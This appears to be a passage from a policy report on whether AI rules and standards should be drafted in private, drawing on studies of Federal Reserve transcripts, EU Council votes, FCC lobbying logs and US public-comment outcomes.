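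The French debated in front of spectators and newspaper reporters. Radical delegates insisted on roll-call votes so that people could circulate their opponents' names in Paris. Elster concludes that many delegates spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear, and that this helped defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. In a later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he adds that he has not found one delegate publicly changing his mind in more than 20,000 pages of French records, though he may have missed some.

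The Philadelphia convention also shows how delegates can serve their own interests when they meet without an audience. Oliver Ellsworth owned federal debt but no state debt, and he argued that the new government should take on only federal debts. Elster suspects that in public Ellsworth would have felt obliged to include the state debts, to make his argument look less selfish.

Another bargain did far more harm to other people. Delegates from the slave states threatened to leave unless the constitution protected slavery, and the convention gave way. Enslaved people had no delegates, so they were in the position of the third party in the example above. Publicity alone might not have helped them, though, since most of them could not vote for the delegates or punish them. Elster makes a similar point about future generations, who have to live under a constitution but cannot send anyone to the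 assembly that writes it.

Elster recommends closed committees and open plenary debates. He thinks the Philadelphia convention had too little publicity and the French assembly too much, and that Spain may have come closer to the right balance in 1978, when a committee worked in secret. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* also reports a comparison of six cases in which the formal process tended to succeed when informal talks accompanied it and to fail otherwise.

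These examples cannot isolate the effect of secrecy. The French assembly met while royal troops were nearby and crowds in Paris were angry, which would have frightened delegates even if nobody had published their speeches. Elster himself calls the historical evidence mostly anecdotal. He thinks it can suggest how publicity works but cannot establish whether its overall effect is good.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

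A better test came from an accident at the US central bank. Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

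Researchers can read what the same people said before and after they learned that outsiders would see it. The change was not a response to bad discussions in the committee, which removes a common problem in comparing open and closed bodies.

Greenspan had told Congress that publication would inhibit members from testing half-formed ideas. He feared the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence for part of this. Once members knew about the transcripts, they were less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman.

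Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse far more of what members said. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after, looking only at the 19 people who were members when it happened. They also analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the state of the economy, which they spend several weeks preparing for. They then discuss what to do about interest rates more spontaneously, usually after the chairman has given his view.

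The discussion of interest rates became more formal. Members made 15.7% fewer statements and asked 29.4% fewer questions, but they spoke 29.9% more words and cited 44.6% more numbers. In the discussion of the economy, they cited 53.2% more numbers, and the fall in questions was too small to distinguish from chance. Members seem to have arrived with longer prepared remarks and argued with one another less.

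Some of this may have had other causes. After 1993 the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts, which could have removed short interruptions. The economy was also changing, and central bankers everywhere may have been becoming more technical.

Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with more and less experience in the Federal Reserve system. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more. This comparison removes the effects of anything that changed for the whole committee at once.

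Newer members used more figures and covered more topics, relative to their senior colleagues, when they described the economy. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect, in which people prepare better when others will judge their work. But in the discussion of interest rates, the newer members spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent. This conformity effect resembles what Prat's earlier model predicted. The measure of dissenting language barely changed on average across all members, so the evidence of lost dissent is stronger for newcomers than for the committee as a whole.

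To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. From this they infer that the newcomers were bringing more useful information, and that the gain from discipline was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

That conclusion weakens the case for secrecy, but influence is an indirect measure of how good a decision is. A well-prepared speech can influence a discussion without improving the decision, and neither study tested whether the committee set better interest rates.

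Members could also have moved their candid discussions elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The governors were the easiest members to visit because they worked in the same buildings in Washington. But Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, so private visits probably do not explain the changes.

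Publication may discourage people from changing their minds as well as from dissenting. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, by Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes, models a committee whose members share information and then vote. In the model, if outsiders can see both stages, less able members vote for their original view even when the discussion has convinced them that it is wrong, because switching would reveal their initial mistake. When the discussion is private, they follow the group's combined evidence. Madison had made much the same point about the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia.

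### Ministers in public

Unlike central bankers, who share one legal mandate, the ministers who amend and adopt EU laws in the Council of the European Union represent national governments that often want different things. Since 2009 the EU treaties have required these ministers to debate and vote on legislation in public. Officials still do most of the detailed bargaining beforehand, in private working groups.

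In *Striking a Pose* (2013), the political scientist James Cross found that governments tended to take more extreme positions in Council bargaining when its records were more accessible. This is what Stasavage's model predicts, although controversial laws may attract both more extreme positions and more demands for openness.

For *The Silence of Ministers* (2013), Stéphanie Novak interviewed people who took part in EU Council negotiations and asked why ministers so rarely vote against proposals they dislike. She found that ministers who expect to lose often keep quiet and join the majority, because voting no would make their defeat visible to voters at home. The public record then shows agreement that did not exist.

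Publicity may make governments sound tougher at the start of a negotiation and more agreeable at the end. Both would mislead outsiders about what each government would accept. But the ministers in Novak's study also have something to hide, since voters might reasonably want to know that their government opposed a law and lost. Neither study shows that openness made EU laws worse.

### Negotiated rulemaking

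American agencies have tried negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency brings companies, campaigners, state officials and others onto a committee to agree on the text of a proposed rule. The agency then normally publishes the proposal for public comment. Philip Harter, a lawyer who helped design the procedure in the early 1980s, expected it to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits, because the people most likely to sue would already have agreed to the text.

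The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 includes a requirement close to the condition in the worked example. Before setting up a committee, an agency must consider whether it can find people to adequately represent each interest the rule would significantly affect. It must also announce the proposed members so that anyone who feels left out can apply to join.

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese found little sign that negotiating rules brought the promised reductions in delay and litigation. The EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for its rules in general. Opponents went to court over half of the 12 negotiated rules he examined, compared with about a quarter of the agency's significant rules.

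Harter replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had wrongly included some rules that did not rest on a completed agreement, or in which the agency had departed from what the committee agreed. He said Coglianese had also counted time when agencies delayed after the committee had finished. He argued that the lawsuits were mostly minor, or concerned matters outside the agreement.

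Harter's objections matter for judging negotiations that succeed. But an agency deciding whether to start one cannot know whether it will succeed, so it should count failures and delays as well as successes. Twelve rules are also too few to settle the argument about litigation, especially since agencies choose which rules to negotiate.

Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) interviewed 152 participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those in the negotiations rated both the process and the resulting rules more highly. This is good evidence that participants valued the talks, but interviewing them cannot measure any harm the rules did to people who were absent. In the worked example, both negotiators would have said they were satisfied.

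Negotiated rulemaking is also a weaker test of secrecy than it appears, because federal law generally requires the committees to meet in public. Members can still talk privately between sessions. The research therefore mainly concerns the value of bringing opposing interests together before an agency publishes its proposal, which it can also do in public.

### Do AI drafters resemble central bankers?

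The Federal Reserve studies provide the best evidence on secrecy, but the committee members they cover differ from most people who write AI rules. The members are public officials who pursue the same legal goals, return to the same decision eight times a year, and disagree mostly about what the evidence means. People drafting an AI rule often disagree about who should bear its costs, and they must agree on dozens of clauses that they can trade against one another.

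The independent chairs of the EU code of practice were probably most like the central bankers, because they were experts with reputations to protect who had to reach a view on technical questions. Publishing their discussions might have made them argue less freely but prepare more carefully. The government delegates who negotiated the AI treaty were more like EU ministers, so posturing would be the larger worry.

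It is less clear whether closed drafting helps JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards. Its experts discuss technical questions, as central bankers do, but some of them work for companies that will have to follow the standards. An employee who makes a concession in a private meeting may still have to explain it to her manager. Closing the meeting to the public leaves her under pressure from her employer and excludes outsiders who might have pushed her the other way.

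## The case for private talks with a public record

Some reformers think that both sides focus too much on whether meetings are open. They argue that opening a meeting changes little if only companies can afford to prepare for it and attend, and that private meetings do little harm if the participants represent those the rule will affect and outsiders can find out who asked for what. These reformers would let drafters talk privately, but would also balance the membership, pay some participants and require a public record.

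The EPA's toxic air rules support their first point, since industry dominated even the comment period, when anyone could write in.

### Who can afford to take part

Open access can favor a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose a lenient clause in a standard for AI hiring systems would save one developer €2 million and cost a million job applicants €5 each. The applicants would lose €5 million in total, more than twice what the developer would gain, but each of them would have only €5 at stake.

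Suppose sending an expert to the drafting committee costs €200,000 in fees, travel and working time. The developer might well pay that, but no applicant would spend it to save €5. The applicants could send someone if each gave 20 cents, but somebody would have to organise the collection, and those who refused to pay would benefit anyway. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

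Money is only one obstacle. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, in *Democratizing Rule Development*, point out that many people never hear about a rule that affects them, or assume that the agency will look after their interests. In the 2018 fiscal year, nearly a third of proposed US rules received no comments, and fewer than 6% received more than 100.

People who do comment may not know what kind of argument officials can use. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes the pair's earlier research on five energy and environmental proposals. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised groups sent very long comments that seemed meant to prepare for a lawsuit.

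Publishing more documents can even make a process harder to follow. After the comment period on one telephone rule closed, the FCC received 2,237 further comments and notices of meetings. In *Standards Transparency* (2026), Heather Flanagan, a standards consultant, describes a similar problem in organisations that publish nearly everything. Experienced participants, she writes, know which drafts are only one person's proposal and which mailing lists people have abandoned, but outsiders have to work this out for themselves, and most don't have the time.

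### Logging private contacts

The FCC's "permit-but-disclose" rule lets people meet officials privately about a proposed rule, but they must then file a memo that lists everyone who took part and summarises the data and arguments they presented. The memo is normally due within two business days, according to *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. They must also file any document they showed the officials, although they can black out confidential parts of the public copy.

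Under the FCC's rule, outsiders learn who met whom, when, and what the visitors argued. The FCC does not require a transcript or explicitly ask for a record of how officials responded, so an official can still think aloud. A similar rule would let an AI developer describe a weakness in its model without publishing instructions for exploiting it.

The log used to have large gaps. Visitors who offered no new data or arguments did not have to file anything, so their opponents might never learn that a meeting had happened. The FCC acknowledged in its *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2010) that many of the notices people did file were only a sentence or two long. It received only one or two complaints a year about such proceedings, but it could not estimate how many violations went unreported.

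The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, examined four FCC rules in 2007. It found that most of the hundreds of meeting notices seemed to meet the requirements, but several did not. One omitted both the name of the organisation at the meeting and what it had discussed.

The FCC tightened the rule in 2011 and now requires a memo for every such meeting, naming those present. *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) explains why the FCC rejected some stronger measures. The commissioners thought that banning private meetings would deprive them of useful information and that recording every meeting was impractical. They also worried that visitors would dispute summaries written by staff. Lobbyists therefore write the memos about their own meetings, though officials receive a copy and can ask for corrections. GAO's findings predate these changes, so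 they are not evidence of how well the current rule works.

A more serious gap is that the duty to disclose generally starts only when the FCC publishes a proposal. Under eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings*, people can discuss a petition for a new rule, or a notice of inquiry, without disclosing anything. The log therefore misses much of the pre-proposal stage, which worries critics of closed drafting most. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in the Federal Register (2014) that agencies not restrict private contacts before a proposal, and it left disclosure optional. To answer the critics, a log for AI rules would have to begin when the drafters begin work.

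Even a complete log of meetings can miss other advantages, such as advance notice of a vote. Nine of the people and organisations that GAO consulted said FCC staff had told them which rules were coming up for a vote. That information was confidential until a week before the vote, when a ban on lobbying also began. Those who heard early could arrange a meeting at the best moment, while consumer and public interest groups generally did not hear until it was too late to lobby.

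A log can also show an imbalance without correcting it. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the 2025 meetings of 13 European Commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules and found that 84% were with business groups and 7.8% with civil society (reported in The Good Lobby, 2026).

### Balanced membership and declared interests

Choosing members more carefully addresses that imbalance directly. The European Commission takes advice from about 660 expert groups and 460 subgroups, and its 2016 rules commit it to "strive for a balanced composition". A public register lists the members. Experts appointed as individuals, who are supposed to act independently, must declare their interests so that officials can check for conflicts. EUbusiness reports that officials must also publish agendas, minutes and the experts' submissions, and that members who lose a vote can make their dissent public.

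Under these rules, outsiders can learn far more about the members than about the experts in JTC 21, whose affiliations the Commission could not supply. The discussions usually stay private. A group can meet in public only if the responsible Commission department agrees and a majority of members vote for it. The European Commission's *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, sent to the Ombudsman after she opened an inquiry in July 2024, reports 178 public meetings since December 2017. That is about one meeting for every six groups and subgroups now on the register, over more than six years. The Commission argued that the work depends on mutual trust and that experts should be able to speak freely.

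The promise of balance is weaker than it looks. In *European Commission reforms expert groups*, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained that the Commission had not committed to ensuring fair representation. Depending on the expertise they want, officials can also invite only some members to a meeting, such as companies and campaigners but not governments. The Commission says it usually invites everyone. But the register could show a balanced group even if attendance at an important meeting was not balanced, so outsiders also need attendance lists.

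### Minutes published after a delay

Minutes can show which arguments persuaded a group. If the group publishes them later, members can change their minds without an immediate public reaction. The delay does not remove the pressure entirely, though. Members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee became more formal even though their transcripts would stay private for five years.

A five-year delay would also be far too long for someone with only two months to comment on an AI standard. A drafting committee could instead publish its minutes with the first full draft. Members could then finish their first round of bargaining in private, and commenters could still see the reasons for the draft. The Federal Reserve studies do not test such a short delay, and members might behave much as they would if the minutes were published immediately.

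The committee would also have to decide whether to name speakers. Minutes without names would protect an engineer who admits that her company's tests miss certain failures. But they would also hide a company's repeated attempts to weaken a clause, which is the evidence researchers need to identify regulatory capture. One compromise would be to attribute formal proposals for new wording but keep the discussion anonymous.

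The quality of the minutes also matters. The Commission requires its expert groups' minutes to be "meaningful and complete", but gives officials flexibility in writing them. Officials can also withhold documents to protect certain public or private interests.

### Early drafts and options papers

An options paper lists the choices drafters are considering before they pick one. Outsiders can see which remedies are still possible and object if an important one is missing, but they don't learn who persuaded the drafters to favor one option unless there is also a log.

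US agencies use similar tools, including requests for information and the advance notices that Yackee studied. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski surveyed 43 federal agencies for the Administrative Conference and studied 21 of them closely. They found more early consultation than scholars had expected, and officials repeatedly praised the written requests. But most agencies had no regular system for deciding when to consult or whom to invite. Many of the opportunities were open to anyone who volunteered, so the researchers expected them to attract the same unbalanced set of participants as ordinary comment periods.

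Their most impressive example comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was designing forms to explain mortgages to borrowers. Before formally proposing a rule, the bureau put prototypes online and let people click on the parts they liked or disliked. It received more than 27,000 comments and emails. It also tested the forms in five rounds of individual interviews and revised them after each round.

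The method suited mortgage forms because borrowers are the best judges of whether they understand them. It might work equally well for a notice telling job applicants that an AI system will assess them. Most people could contribute much less to a draft on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski suggest that agencies try especially hard to reach independent experts, who need the least preparation.

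Options papers can also be too vague. Some participants told GAO they found it much easier to comment on a specific proposal than on a general subject, so drafters might do best to include sample wording for each option.

The Administrative Conference study relied heavily on what officials said about their own agencies. It is good evidence of which methods agencies use, but it did not measure whether early consultation produced better rules. Much of that consultation also depends on political support. President Biden ordered agencies to widen participation in 2023, and the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The Department of Energy's approach is more durable because the department adopted a rule that commits it to early workshops and requests for comment on appliance standards.

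### Written reasons for rejecting comments

If drafters have to explain why they rejected a comment, a group without lobbyists can at least find out what was wrong with its argument, or show that the drafters had no good answer. But the explanation doesn't have to reveal who influenced the first draft, and it covers only points that commenters raised.

US agencies already have this duty to respond, but Holm and Goodwin argue that judges mostly fault them for ignoring technical arguments or failing to balance competing interests. A comment about how a rule would affect one neighborhood carries less legal weight, so officials have less reason to take it seriously. The duty may therefore help well-resourced groups most, unless drafters also have to answer evidence from personal experience.

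### Paying people to participate

A grant of €200,000 would help the job applicants in the invented example send someone to the committee, which none of these records would do. Greens/EFA noted that non-governmental organisations often need financial support to take part properly, and the EU already gives grants to some groups that represent societal interests in standards work.

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that even extensive consultation usually costs little compared with the effects of a major rule. If a rule has a $100 million effect on the economy, for example, a $1 million consultation would cost 1% of that. Paying groups to participate is therefore affordable, but they might not change the text. To do so, they would need enough technical skill to challenge company experts and enough votes or allies to get changes adopted.

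A campaign group that relies on the drafting body for its budget may hesitate to criticise it. Multi-year grants from a separate funder would reduce that risk. Publishing the grants would let outsiders judge how independent the group is.

### What could go wrong

Lobbyists may respond to a log by moving their conversations to places where they won't be logged. OSHA's monthly meetings with the formaldehyde industry never appeared in its index, and an FCC official who wants to hide a conversation can presumably leave it out of the log too. An incomplete log might even mislead outsiders who assume it is complete.

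The FCC has one useful safeguard against this. It cannot use information from a private meeting to support a rule unless that information is in the public record, so a company that wants the agency to rely on its data has a reason to file it. The incentive is weaker for a company that only wants officials to drop an idea, because it may have no data it needs the agency to use. The incentive would also be weaker in a treaty negotiation or a standards committee, where no judge checks whether the public record supports the text.

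Record-keeping takes time too, which could matter if drafters were responding to a newly discovered danger in an AI model. The FCC lets people talk first in an emergency, as long as its staff promptly put a summary in the record. A short memo is unlikely to delay a rule by much, and the FCC noted that most visitors were already filing some kind of notice. Workshops, grants and rounds of testing take much longer, so in an urgent case drafters could postpone those and still keep the log.

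Secrecy for security reasons is harder to handle. The FCC exempts classified information and military matters from disclosure, and a body writing AI safety rules would probably need a similar exemption. Officials could also apply it to ordinary lobbying unless someone independent checked how they used it.

Balance is the hardest part of the proposal, because someone has to decide who represents the public. Suppose a committee of ten has four company employees, four campaigners and two academics. If companies fund both academics, six of the ten members have ties to industry, even though the committee looks balanced. Declarations of interest would reveal the funding, but the organisers would still have to decide whether it matters.

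Campaign groups can also disagree with the people they claim to speak for, and Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski acknowledge that such groups may not convey the full range of their members' views. The two researchers think an agency needs to hear from every relevant interest, but not from every person. An agency that draws up the list of interests could still leave out its most troublesome critics. Choosing citizens at random would make this harder, but those citizens would need the most help to understand a technical draft. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski also found few US agencies that had tried anything similar.

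## Whether public comment changes a published draft

Closed drafting would matter much less if public comment reliably fixed bad drafts. In the invented strictness-scale example, industry's advantage in the private group disappeared once the drafters moved all the way to what commenters wanted. Researchers can study how far real drafters move, at least at US agencies, because the proposal, the comments and the final rule are public.

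Early studies disagreed about whether businesses influence rules more than other commenters do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marissa Golden found little evidence of disproportionate business influence in 1998. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business commenters, but not others, influenced the content of final rules (cited in Fan and Yao, *Who Gets Heeded?*, 2026).

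### How often agencies accept a comment

Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, examined 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, from seven US agencies. He divided the comments into 708 issues and found that the agencies made changes in response to 42% of them. They agreed to 54% of requests for clearer wording but only 38% of requests for substantive changes. Objections to a rule's legal basis got the longest answers and succeeded 14% of the time.

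Agencies turned down 65% of requests for stricter rules, compared with 59% of requests for less strict ones. Someone who thinks an AI draft is too lenient would be making the first kind of request. It made no difference whether several commenters raised the same point.

Even the 42% may overstate the comment period's influence. Shapiro suggests that an agency may "over-propose", including requirements it is ready to give up so that it can look responsive later. It may also choose to act on comments that leave the core of the rule unchanged.

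Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran et al. and Fan and Yao both summarise, covers many more rules. Love looked at 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and distinguished between an agency citing a comment and changing the binding text. About two thirds of the citations came with no change to that text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

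Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. In a Yale Law Journal essay, Levin traces how the duty to answer significant comments evolved over eight decades as courts and agencies interpreted a sparse statute. An agency can meet this duty by explaining why it disagrees with a comment.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, the largest collection so far. It uses language models to match comments with agencies' responses. Among the comments that got a response, agencies agreed with 25%, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the rest received only an acknowledgement or an answer that the software could not classify.

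Agencies accepted roughly a third to two fifths of the items counted in all three studies, although Shapiro counted issues, Love counted citations, and Spangher and colleagues counted answered comments. The acceptance rate for all comments is presumably lower, because Love's figure leaves out comments that agencies never cited and Spangher's leaves out those they never answered. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of comments to a response, although many of the others came from mass campaigns.

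More encouragingly, they also report that agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments on modified provisions. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26%. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of the cases they checked. But these percentages cover only provisions that changed, so they don't measure how likely a provision is to change.

None of these researchers judged whether the rejected comments should have been accepted. An agency that rejected two thirds of the comments it received might have been stubborn, or many of the comments might have been bad.

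### Text that changes without a comment

Much of a proposed rule changes before it becomes final. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules from 2016 to 2026. He broke each text into obligations, which he defined as sentences stating what someone must, must not or may do. Only 32% of the proposed obligations reappeared in a recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 came back modified, while agencies added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal.

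If two thirds of the obligations in a draft are gone by the end, its drafters can hardly have settled the outcome, which looks like a good reply to critics of closed drafting. At the Treasury, 57% of proposed obligations survived, compared with 19% at the Interior Department. Leahey suggests that some agencies may do more of their revising before they publish a draft.

But the survival rate depends heavily on how researchers decide whether two sentences express the same obligation. Leahey's software compares grammatical structure, so, as he acknowledges, a duty that an agency keeps but rewords will seem to have been removed. Spangher and colleagues combined text-matching software with a language model and found a higher survival rate. Fan and Yao scored how similar two sentences were in meaning, accepted fairly loose matches, and found a counterpart for nearly everything.

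| Study | Rules compared | Proposed obligations with a match in the final rule | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 | 32% | 68% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 | 57% | 43% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 | 98% | 2% |

Fan and Yao studied only EPA rules, which may explain part of the gap, and their loose matching may sometimes have paired two different duties on the same subject. Still, an agency can revise much of a draft while dropping little of it. By their count, the EPA revised about half of the obligations it had proposed, and they could still match nearly all of the revised obligations to the originals.

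The researchers then checked whether anyone had commented on the obligations that changed. Their software searched 70,075 comments and found matches for only 684 of 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6%. The EPA revised roughly 6,300 obligations. Even if those included all 684, about nine in ten of the revised obligations would have had no matching comment.

Agencies can therefore change much of a draft while responding little to comments, because they also rewrite drafts for other reasons. Fan and Yao mention White House review, second thoughts among the agency's own experts, statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

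Obligations that at least five commenters addressed changed 69% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. This may be because controversial rules change more throughout. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also seemed to matter little. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations that someone opposed and 68% of those that someone supported.

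The 5.6% figure is probably too low. More than half of the comments in the researchers' wider EPA collection arrived only as attachments, which organisations often use for technical submissions. The researchers recovered the text of only a sample of these attachments. A commenter can also challenge the reasoning behind a whole rule without naming any clause. If the agency accepts the argument, it may have to rewrite dozens of obligations that nobody mentioned.

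Some changes may come from private meetings held during or after the comment period. OIRA, the White House office that reviews significant rules, must meet outside parties who ask. *Behind the Scenes of Regulation* (Shatilov, 2026) reports early results from 318 pairs of proposed and final rules. For 70% of the rules, at least one organisation both commented and attended an OIRA meeting. Individuals were the largest group of commenters, but none attended a meeting. Shatilov has not yet measured whether the meetings changed the rules.

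### Companies and small investors at the SEC

Two large studies examine whose comments succeed at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In one, described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. SEC proposals ask the public specific questions, so the researchers could compare each answer with the draft and then with the outcome.

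Companies agreed with the SEC's draft 64% of the time and small investors 39% of the time. When the researchers controlled for the question being answered, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the draft. For provisions that the SEC went on to adopt, the gap was 1.2 points.

On this evidence, companies do best in the first published draft, as critics of early lobbying would expect. Companies that had met SEC officials were also 7.2 points more likely to agree with the proposal. About 15% of companies' answers were accompanied by a meeting, compared with 1% of small investors' answers. Downing and colleagues acknowledge, though, that agreeing with a proposal does not show that a company influenced it.

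They also found that the SEC cited academics, auditors and lawyers far more often than these experts' success would predict. Officials seem to use expert letters to justify a rule even when they reject the experts' position. Love's distinction between hearing a commenter and heeding one applies here too.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, asked whether the changes that commenters won made the rule better, a question most researchers in this area avoid. They studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance from 2007 to 2023 and more than 6,600 letters. These rules exist mainly to protect shareholders from self-serving managers. Over 96% of the letters from public companies took the managers' side by asking for less oversight or more discretion, compared with about 29% of the letters from academics.

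The SEC cited the companies' letters 69% more often than academics' letters and made more changes in the direction the companies wanted, even after the researchers accounted for each letter's length and sophistication. Du and colleagues suspect that officials listen to commenters who can afford to sue.

The researchers then looked at share prices over the three days around the release of each final rule. Companies that had won a change favoring managers lost 0.7% relative to the market, while companies whose letters had not won one gained 0.7%. Investors apparently thought the concessions were bad for shareholders. If the SEC had deliberately proposed too much and then retreated as everyone expected, prices should have barely moved, so the result also counts against the over-proposing theory for these rules.

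Share prices over three days are a narrow measure of the public interest, and the companies that won concessions may have differed from the others in ways that affected those prices. But this measure comes from outside the dispute, which helps in applying Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The result also suggests that a comment period can improve a bad draft but can also make a sound one worse.

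### Rules that agencies withdraw

Researchers who compare proposed and final rules miss the cases where there is no final rule. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes how Alex Acs and Cary Coglianese studied such cases using data on 69 agencies from 2008 to 2014. Agencies proposed fewer rules when business lobbied them heavily. They were nearly certain to withdraw a proposed rule if businesses that had recently spent large amounts on lobbying submitted comments against it.

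Acs and Coglianese think lobbying works partly as a warning to officials about which companies have the money and political support to fight the rule in Congress, the White House or the courts. Older lobbying had less effect, which fits this explanation because it is weaker evidence that a company is ready to fight now. Companies may also lobby hardest against proposals that are already in trouble, so some of these rules might have failed anyway.

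Small investors have some of this blocking power too. When the SEC dropped a provision, they were about 7 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to have wanted it dropped. Downing and colleagues suggest that officials who meet strong opposition find it easier to abandon a provision than to rewrite it. The logical outgrowth doctrine gives them a legal reason to abandon it.

The power to block a rule is much more useful to a company that wants no rule than to campaigners who want a stronger one. Campaigners who want an AI standard to include outside testing, for example, gain nothing if the drafters abandon it, so they may have to accept a weak text.

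### Mass campaigns

Groups without lobbyists often ask thousands of supporters to send the same letter. Steven Balla and colleagues studied about 1,000 such campaigns on 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. One of the researchers reports, in an account for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, that the EPA acknowledged 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the ordinary comments from companies and organisations. But it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average, and to each campaign three times.

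The researchers compared the changes people asked for with those the EPA made, on five points such as who the rule covered and when it took effect. Requests from organisations matched the outcome 42% of the time, and requests from campaigns 26%. Of the 21 rules, 18 changed in several directions at once, so the rules did not clearly become stricter or more lenient overall.

In the chapter *Policy Influence*, political scientist Devin Judge-Lord objects that this comparison treats technical comments and mass campaigns as rivals when they can be parts of one strategy. An environmental group's lawyers may write a technical comment while its organisers collect letters to give that comment political weight. He therefore compared whole coalitions, and found little evidence that mass campaigns directly made a coalition more successful. Coalitions did better when they brought in more members of Congress,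 but members more often sided with business-led coalitions.

At the SEC, at least, a politician's rank seems to matter less than the argument. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, looked at comments that members of Congress submitted between 2010 and 2022 and whether the SEC cited them. Comments from committee chairs and majority-party members got no better response than others, but higher-quality comments did. Given Love's findings, however, a citation is weak evidence that the SEC changed anything.

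Advocacy groups have had some success in getting officials to address new subjects in a rule. Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, examined 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 1993 to 2020. When groups raised concerns about who bears the burden of a policy, the final rule more often changed to address them. These changes need not add a binding duty, but they suggest that officials do take up points their drafts left out.

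Public comment cannot change a draft if the agency skips the comment period. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, counted about 600 final rules from six US science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration. The agencies had bypassed public comment for 182 of them, though some of those may have qualified for legal exceptions. In the EU, *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) reports that the European Commission relied partly on targeted online meetings for its recent fast-tracked legislative packages, and that most attendees were interest organisations.

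### Comments on AI policy

Tran and colleagues collected comments sent to ten US agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, which removed most individuals, and counted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a comment of the same length from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and all types of commenter cited them at similar rates.

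Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not achieve information capture through public comments alone, since companies did not overwhelm agencies with literature. They see a greater risk in a small number of organisations promoting their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of commenters' citations to their own publications.

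The citation count does not reliably measure how much technical information companies supply, because a developer can describe its own safety tests at length without citing anyone. The researchers also removed reports that commenters had attached, which might have held the most detailed material. Companies can also leave the documentation to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

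Most importantly, the study measures the evidence that people supplied, not whether officials acted on it. Many of the 40 proceedings had not produced a regulation, so the researchers had no outcome to test. A company with four citations and a private meeting could have got what it wanted even if universities sent better evidence.

Comments on AI policy do not always come mainly from industry. In March 2025 a Californian working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and received more than 60 submissions. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. The final version summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it. But the report is only advisory, so companies had less reason to fight over its wording than over a binding rule.

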